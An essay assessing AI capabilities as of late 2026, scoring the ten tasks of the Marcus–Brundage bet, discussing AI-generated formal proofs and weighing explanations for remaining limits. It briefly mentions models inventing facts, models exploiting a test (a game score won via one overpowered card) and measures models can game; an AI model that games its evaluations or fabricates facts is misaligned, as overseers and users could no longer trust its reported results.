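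Checking answers works better than voting on them because only one attempt has to be correct. On Thinkingbox, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 10.9% of tasks, but at least once for 89.4%. With a perfect check and unlimited retries, it would beat the single-attempt score of every model in the test. Proof checkers give mathematicians a nearly perfect check.

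An imperfect check also helps. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a reviewer sends back 90% of its wrong results, about 2.4% of the results that get through will be wrong.

An insurance office doesn't have the program that graded the Thinkingbox tasks. Someone would have to write down exactly which records should change for every request, and that is most of the work. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so nothing in the agent's behaviour would have prompted a retry. Each test attempt also began with a fresh copy of the data, whereas in a real office the agent might have cancelled the wrong booking before any reviewer looked. The argument that checks can make up for unreliable models is therefore largely right for code and mathematics, but much weaker for work where the only check is a person who knows the case.

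### Twenty attempts at 500 tasks

A test that could overturn the claim would use 500 office tasks from ten industries, written after the system's release and kept private. The system would attempt each task 20 times, with a different person wording the request each time and tools occasionally timing out. The system's developer could include any number of votes, reviewing models and automatic checks, but the system would have no access to the grading program, and nobody could step in. Every action the system took would count, even if it later reversed it.

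To overturn the claim, the system would have to get all 20 attempts right on at least 475 of the 500 tasks. If its failures were spread evenly, it would need to succeed on about 99.7% of attempts. It would also have to finish all 10,000 attempts without a serious and irreversible mistake, such as paying the wrong person or deleting a customer's records. A clean record over that many attempts would put the true rate of such mistakes below about three in 10,000.

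Experienced clerks should do a sample of the same tasks, with the 20 versions spread over several weeks so that they don't remember the answers. If they got every version right on fewer than 95% of the tasks, the target would drop to the percentage they achieved. If a system passed only in industries where software can check the result, the claim would then apply only to the other industries.

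## The ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet, scored

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. With about 13 months left, AI can very probably do one of them, converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Six more could go either way, depending largely on how the judges interpret a few words. AI fails the other three as worded, so even if the judges gave Brundage all six uncertain tasks today, he would have seven, one fewer than he needs.

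### What the two men signed

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the odds at ten to one. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Both men also pledged to donate their full stake whoever wins, so in practice the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. This pledge makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence. Without it, the bet would make sense for him only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or 91%.

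A panel accepted by both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet, and the judges may consult anyone and take months. They will assess whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a system for it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

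The bet is a fairer test than most arguments about limits because both sides agreed on the wording before anyone knew the results. The tasks come from lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024 as marks of general intelligence, so he can't object that they were chosen to be easy. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because hardware is hard to predict. They also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence, which makes the result harder to reinterpret later.

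The bet is unbalanced even though both sides agreed on its wording. Brundage can lose at most two tasks, and three require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so he has to win at least one of those three. If he had a 90% chance on each of the other seven tasks and a 20% chance on each of the prize tasks, all independent, his chance of winning the eight he needs would be only 27%. A reader commenting under the original post told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

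Early forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, favored Marcus. The question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* stood at 83% for him, with 54 people taking part. Yet forecasters there gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, two years after the bet's deadline, and a 90% chance of doing the proof task by then.

### The count in early December 2026

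At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". His latest count, from 2 September 2026, was "approximately zero" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). He was answering Musk's prediction that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He wrote that smart people can usually avoid making things up, and that the most gifted can write prize-worthy novels. Brundage appears to have published no count of his own since the bet began.

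In that post, Marcus counted the tasks AI had solved, but the judges will ask which are feasible, an easier standard for Brundage to meet. Most of the best evidence on games, proofs and discoveries is also newer than the post.

| Task | Score | Main evidence | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Undecided | Strong on text, but far behind people on a 2026 test of repeated looking | "know when to laugh" |
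| Follow a new novel | Leaning yes | A whole novel fits in a model's input | "reliably" |
| Write biographies and obituaries | Leaning yes | Search supplies facts, though models still invent some | "obvious" hallucinations |
| Learn a new video game quickly | Leaning yes | GPT-6 Astra matched people on small unseen games | "almost any" |
| Write legal briefs | Leaning yes | Software can look up every case cited | "persuasive" |
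| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No | Agents write far larger programs, with faults | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | No | People who judge open-ended work have rejected most AI deliverables | "little or no human involvement" |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | As for books | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | Undecided | The Riemann Hypothesis and other open problems, some with expert guidance | "little or no human involvement", "paradigm-shifting" |
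| Convert published proofs for checking | Yes, very probably | Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups | "arbitrary" |

The scores for films, novels, books and screenplays are inferences from tests on other material, so they are less certain than those for games and proofs.

### Films, novels and obituaries

The film task comes from a challenge Marcus proposed in 2014. A system has to watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and describe the characters' motives and how they change. Its summary must not spoil the ending or include anything that didn't happen. Much of a film is dialogue, which a model can handle as text, but a twist may depend on a glance or an object at the edge of the frame. Models did far worse than people on the visual exam for active observers, though newer models may well do better.

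Judges could test whether a system knows when to laugh by recording an audience's laughter and asking the system to mark the funny moments. People don't all laugh at the same places, so it is fair to expect the system to match the audience only as well as one viewer matches the rest. Without that baseline, a panel could fail almost any viewer, even a human.

Novels are easier because the whole work is text. At about 100,000 words, a typical novel takes up less than a seventh of a million-token input. The difficulty is that the model must answer questions "reliably", including ones that go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people. If a model gets 98% of answers right and the judges ask 50 questions, it will make at least one mistake about 64% of the time. Ordinary readers also forget names and misremember scenes, so Brundage would probably win this task if the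 judges compared the model with them, but not if they expected perfection.

The standard for biographies and obituaries is looser. The system must avoid "obvious" hallucinations, and a later amendment requires it to match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. If each obituary contained 50 checkable facts, 61% of obituaries would be free of errors at one error per hundred facts, and 95% at one per thousand. A system could still pass with some mistakes, since not every error is obvious. The hardest subjects would be people about whom little was published, because models most often invent facts about them.

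### A game, a brief and a bug

The video game task requires a system to master the basics of "almost any" new game within minutes or hours. Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games comes close, but those games are small, and models were still losing most runs of Slay the Spire at its hardest setting. The phrase "the basics" helps Brundage, because winning at the hardest setting goes beyond them. Legal briefs must be cogent and persuasive and must not invent any cases. Automatic lookup can largely prevent invented cases, and the scaffolding for it fits easily within ten person-weeks. The judges must decide whether the arguments are persuasive.

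The code task is much stricter. The system must reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, working from a description in plain language or from conversations with a non-expert. An agent that left an average of one bug per 10,000 lines, scattered at random, would write a bug-free program of that length 37% of the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it would have to average about one bug per 95,000 lines, a standard few professional programmers would meet.

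Agents that can write computer-checked mathematics could, in principle, get round this by proving that a program meets an exact specification. But the specification would have to come from a non-expert's plain description, and no proof can show that it captures what that person wanted. The task looks within reach if the judges take "bug-free" to mean "no faults that testers could find in a month", but not if they take it literally.

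### Arbitrary proofs

The proof-conversion task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and after he discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, a footnote narrowed the test to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone could reach from those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be announced. A system must convert all 20 papers to succeed, so one that converts 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

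Two projects in 2026 were much longer and harder than an ordinary paper. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with some of the most advanced number theory of the time. In September, Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof that a computer can check. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

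The classification of finite simple groups is larger still, with a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, as primes are of whole numbers, and the proof shows that the list of them is complete. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a checked version, which dozens of agents produced in 24 days under the direction of its staff. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

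Both projects used Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The proof task doesn't forbid human involvement, so the human direction in these projects is allowed. One researcher working for 11 days is far below ten person-weeks, and three people working full time for 24 days would slightly exceed that. Both projects are much bigger than a single paper, so the human work needed should not be a problem for the judges' test.

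These theorems are not a random sample, however, and a system that converts two famous proofs might still fail on one obscure paper in 20. The panel would also have to decide how to score papers with errors like those Axiom found. If a paper contains a false step, a faithful conversion is impossible, and the system has to repair the argument or say that it fails. The sensible ruling would be to count either as a success.

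People would also have to check that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone defined "finite simple group" so that no group qualified, any claim about all finite simple groups would be true but worthless. The reading is manageable for 20 theorems, and the need for it is the main reason to wait for the panel before calling this task settled.

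### How much did Alpöge do?

The discovery task asks for "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the candidates from 2026. In May, an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The release set off a heated dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians. In October the company released hundreds more results, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

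OpenAI's October results are hard to use as evidence about human involvement because the company disclosed little about how it got them. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate. He allowed that the system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean in a field where a program can check the answers. His complaint is fair, and a panel would need that information before counting the results.

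The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can be from the best smooth estimate of it. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge's proof derives from a counting method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting a zero that occurs three times as three. So if a polynomial of degree $d$ has a zero of multiplicity $m$ at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most $d/m$ solutions.

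Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combine two ideas from a simplified case, then steered them to the right setting for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. In place of a repeated zero, they used a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from the theory of highly symmetric functions. Claude proposed the chain's length, $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over the numbers up to $X$. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments, and that this one alone would astonish other mathematicians.

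The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, using Claude Code, also checked that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not depend on a false assumption hidden in one of its 175,187 files (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

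In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it needed extensive guidance over months from an exceptional mathematician, and that as far as he could tell current AI could not have done it alone. He didn't mention the bet, but his argument applies to it. Alpöge's letter supports Marcus's main point, since Alpöge chose the setting, which was a large part of the mathematics.

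The timeline covers about six weeks, which is shorter than "months" suggests, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a more general version of the theorem on 16 November. One person's work over six weeks is within the ten person-weeks that the bet allows for any task. Brundage could argue that this budget defines "little" involvement. Marcus could reply that the budget is for setting a system up, and that an expert who picks the line of attack is doing the task. Marcus's argument is stronger, because otherwise the phrase "little or no human involvement" would add nothing to the budget.

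The physics results may help Brundage more, since physics, unlike mathematics, has a Nobel Prize. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one apparently with little human help. But completing an open calculation in theoretical physics usually falls far short of a Nobel-level discovery, and the prize committees tend to wait for experimental confirmation.

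### A proof too long to read

The word "paradigm-shifting" is a further obstacle. Alpöge published no readable paper. He first said one would run to over 250,000 pages, a figure that Marcus repeated in good faith. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days after the announcement that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Even at that length, no one will read it through. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs are not. This is too strict as a definition of proof, because the Riemann Hypothesis is now known to be true whether or not people can learn from the argument. It is a much better objection to "paradigm-shifting", since a result that few people understand has not yet changed how people think.

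It may do so soon. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly and describes ideas in it that he considers new. Marcus had not heard of any new techniques two days after the announcement, but it was too early to tell. The judges should know by the end of 2027 whether other people are using these methods.

The two sides also disagree about how far the achievement extends. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. He points out that the proof relied on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people built over years, and that few other fields have anything like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test. Both can be right, because much of science has no quick test. The judges may rule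 on how general the winning systems are, so the disagreement could affect the bet.

### Prizes for writing

There is no automatic check for books and screenplays, and the terms don't define "caliber". Winning the prize can't be the standard, because luck and timing affect prizes and an Oscar goes to the script of a finished film. A workable test would give experienced prize jurors an unlabelled mix of AI-written manuscripts and recent finalists, and ask which they would shortlist.

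The book task is harder than the screenplay task because it asks for both fiction and non-fiction. Prize-winning non-fiction often depends on interviews and unpublished papers, and if a human researcher supplies these, the book no longer has "little or no" human involvement. A screenplay is short and needs no reporting, so an AI could generate thousands. Someone would still have to pick the best one, which is also human involvement.

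Results on other open-ended work suggest that AI still falls short. Claude Fable 5 failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, which compares agents with ordinary paid professionals, not the best in the world. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's improvement on that index large and important, so the gap is closing. He still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing, which hints at another problem for Brundage. The best system for prose may not be the best for proofs or games, and the bet's terms don't allow a separate system for each task.

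Brundage's most plausible way to reach eight tasks is to win every undecided one and persuade the panel to read "bug-free" the way a software customer would. He would not need a prize-winning book or script, but he would need the discovery task, which he would win if an AI made a major scientific discovery next year from a one-line request. Such discoveries can come sooner than people expect. Just before Alpöge's announcement, for example, forecasters on Metaculus were predicting a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 2035.

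## Whether the remaining limits have one cause

The remaining limits probably don't have a single cause. Researchers and critics offer five main explanations for them, and each implies that the limits should be overcome in a different order. The actual order best fits the idea that training improves whatever a computer can score quickly. But Go programs and office agents still fail at tasks that a computer can score instantly, so there must be at least one other cause.

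Between 2020 and 2023, language models learned to answer common-sense questions and follow simple events. They began to solve unfamiliar grid puzzles in December 2024 and won gold medals in contest mathematics in 2025. In 2026, agents finished day-long software tasks, proved open conjectures and matched people at small, unfamiliar games, and models invented facts less often. Systems are still unreliable at open-ended projects, household chores and repeated office tasks. Nobody has shown a system that keeps improving at one job for months.

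### No symbols and no model of the world

Marcus traces the failures to the design of neural networks, which he says work with examples of a concept but never get its meaning. In his interview with Hoffmann, he explained this with the philosophical distinction between extension and intension. The extension of "even number" is the list 2, 4, 6 and so on, while its intension is the meaning, a whole number that 2 divides exactly. He proposes combining networks with classical AI, which follows explicit rules, and cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example. LeCun also thinks language models lack a model of the world, but he wants networks to learn one from sight and action.

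If Marcus is right, skills that depend on exact rules should be the last ones deep learning masters. He told Hoffmann that generative AI didn't work for the kind of formal reasoning that chess needs. But models have improved quickly at mathematics, which also depends on exact rules. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could barely solve any high-school contest problems in 2024, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Marcus can reply that many of the new proofs were checked in Lean, which is classical software, and that coding agents rely on similar software, such as compilers and tests. This is a good reply, but it supports his remedy of combining networks with classical software better than his claim that networks are bad at formal reasoning, because the networks wrote out the formal steps themselves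 without anyone building rules into them.

Go is the best evidence for Marcus's diagnosis. KataGo had to learn about rings of stones nearly one variety at a time, as a system would if it learned a list of cases without the rule behind them. Robots that can't find an object behind a cupboard door also seem to lack a lasting picture of the room, as LeCun would expect. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder for either man to explain, because a system that works out what each key does and wins in fewer moves than people need has presumably formed some model of the game. Marcus also doubts that his own remedy is enough. He told Hoffmann that a hybrid might get only part of the way to a system that can watch something and figure out how it works.

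### No learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds that an intelligent agent learns continually from the results of its actions, with no separate training period. Patel makes much the same point with his comparison to the saxophone students. On this view, how soon models can do a task depends less on its subject than on how long it takes to learn. The first tasks they master should be those that fit in one sitting, with everything relevant in the model's input, and the last should be jobs that take months to learn, whether they involve code or video.

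Those jobs are indeed the ones where nobody has shown a success. But software agents went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day or more even though their weights did not change during use, and notes helped some of them improve from one task to the next. The explanation also does little to explain failures on the first day. Like the agents, the freelancers whose work sets the standard for the Remote Labor Index start without knowing the client, but the agents still fail most of the projects.

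Sutton could answer that the freelancer has years of practice, while the model has mostly read about other people's practice. That explanation doesn't fit KataGo well, because KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games and still lost to the ring attack.

Patel has become much more optimistic, but he hasn't withdrawn his diagnosis. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and in November he expected it by 2030. He still says, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He changed his forecast because AI has improved very quickly at work that a computer can check. He thinks AI research is mostly work of that kind, so automating it would soon produce systems as generally capable as people.

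### Whatever a computer can score

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts, so other skills may lag only because there is no easy way to score them. Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up on skills whose results are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that it says has not been a focus of reinforcement learning, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

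METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is also based mostly on checkable tasks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many tests into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the questions are.

If this explanation is right, deep learning should overcome its limits in code, proofs and games first, and its limits in judgment later. Progress in physical work should also be slow, because every trial ties up a robot. This is close to what happened. Hallucination also fits, since it became rarer after a prominent test began to penalise wrong answers, although other changes may have contributed.

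Gains on judgment tasks fit this explanation less well. Models' designs for new AI evaluations improved within a year, although there is no automatic test of whether an evaluation is worth running. Some skill must have carried over from tasks that can be scored automatically, perhaps because designing an evaluation involves a lot of coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the reliability of agents, wasn't surprised that models still fell short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

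A more serious problem is that some easily scored skills remain unreliable, including Go and the Thinkingbox office tasks. Training raises a model's average score on the cases it encounters. If a ring of stones almost never appears in self-play, losing to one hardly affects that average. So quick scoring can explain why a skill improves, but not why it still fails in rare cases.

Patel argues that the shortage of scores may not matter for long, because AI research has good scores of its own, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He concedes, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful mathematical questions. But he says that mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want a method that works, so a tireless solver of well-defined problems is more useful to them.

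Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers in the later piece, replied that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that models can't game. Patel pointed out that general methods often start on narrow tests. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics, and both turned out to be useful almost everywhere. He also funded a study of text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data contributed more to progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

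He is probably right that a better learning method would show up on many tests, but Wu's objection still applies to the tests he suggests. Astra's early perfect scores on Epoch's board game came from one overpowered card, so even a measure as simple as winning an unfamiliar game can mislead researchers about whether a model is learning.

### Poor generalization, for reasons nobody knows

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave his explanation in November 2025. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a worse career than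 a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

Sutskever doesn't think evolution accounts for the difference. Evolution could have prepared people to see and move, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be what researchers call a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going before the final result is known. A teenager learning to drive knows at once that a turn went badly, and needs only about ten hours of practice. An agent with that sense might have questioned the blank answers in Epoch's pilot experiment.

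If Sutskever is right, models should gain skills one at a time, in whatever order developers train for them, and test scores should overstate how useful the models are. He suspects that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests. Much of the evidence fits his view. Humanoid robots did far worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, and the best models met most of Epoch's grading criteria without producing work that Epoch would accept.

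Astra's results on private games are evidence against his explanation, unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. The results in *VeRA* are too, because models did almost as well on its hard mathematics problems after researchers rewrote them. His explanation is also the hardest to test, because it describes a gap without giving its cause. He told Patel that he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them.

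### Nothing missing, only time

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts by extending trends, which assumes that no remaining gap will stop them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. Most of their simple extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

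On this view, every gap should be closing at a visible rate, and the order in which they close depends on how far each has left to go. Several are closing quickly, including the gaps on the Remote Labor Index and on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate. But the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time appears to have barely changed since March. Naam calculates that the September figure extrapolated from benchmarks was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate.

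The group's record gives mixed support to its method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. METR's report on Anthropic then surprised them with faster progress than they had expected. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or 1.7, times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

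Forecasters are also candid about where extrapolation should stop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, but thinks they will make experiments far easier without making models "dramatically different in nature".

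### Which explanations can be true together

Most of the proposed explanations can be true together. Sutskever thinks both that developers train towards the tests and that models generalize poorly from that training. He also told Patel that learning on the job is important, and described a future superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn a profession. If networks lack a good model of the world, as Marcus and LeCun think, that could be the cause Sutskever doesn't name.

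The real conflict is between those four views and the idea that nothing is missing, and even there, knowing when each limit was overcome won't settle it. If AI researchers invented a way in 2027 for models to learn on the job, Patel would be right about what had been missing, and the AI Futures Project could still be right about when it arrived. It therefore matters how each limit is overcome.

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful public measure to watch, because its projects are hard to score automatically and it already has a trend. Between its launch and Claude Fable 5's result, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, about a sevenfold increase in the odds of an acceptable project. Two more increases of that size would raise the success rate to 58% and then 91%. The first increase took about a year at most, so a simple extrapolation gives roughly 90% by the end of 2028. If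 the best agent were still below 30% then, while time horizons on software kept doubling, it would be very hard to defend the idea that all the gaps are closing on trend.

A high score would leave the other explanations unresolved, since developers could reach it by collecting huge numbers of human ratings. To separate them, a laboratory could have clients judge a model on ten kinds of open-ended work, train the model on human ratings for five of them, and then have clients judge it again.

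| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| All ten kinds improve steadily before any training on ratings | Nothing basic is missing |
| Training on ratings for five kinds also improves the other five | Skills lagged because nobody could score them cheaply |
| Only the five rated kinds improve | Models generalize poorly |
| One-off projects reach a professional standard, but six months with one client brings no further gain | Models don't learn from experience |
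| Failures persist until developers add an explicit model of the situation | Networks lack symbols or a model of the world |

Some evidence could arrive sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

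Many Steam games take tens of hours and reward practice, so a model that beat all of them with frozen weights would badly weaken the claim that models need to keep learning after training. Doing laundry would test how much quick scoring matters, because a robot can't make millions of quick practice attempts with real towels.
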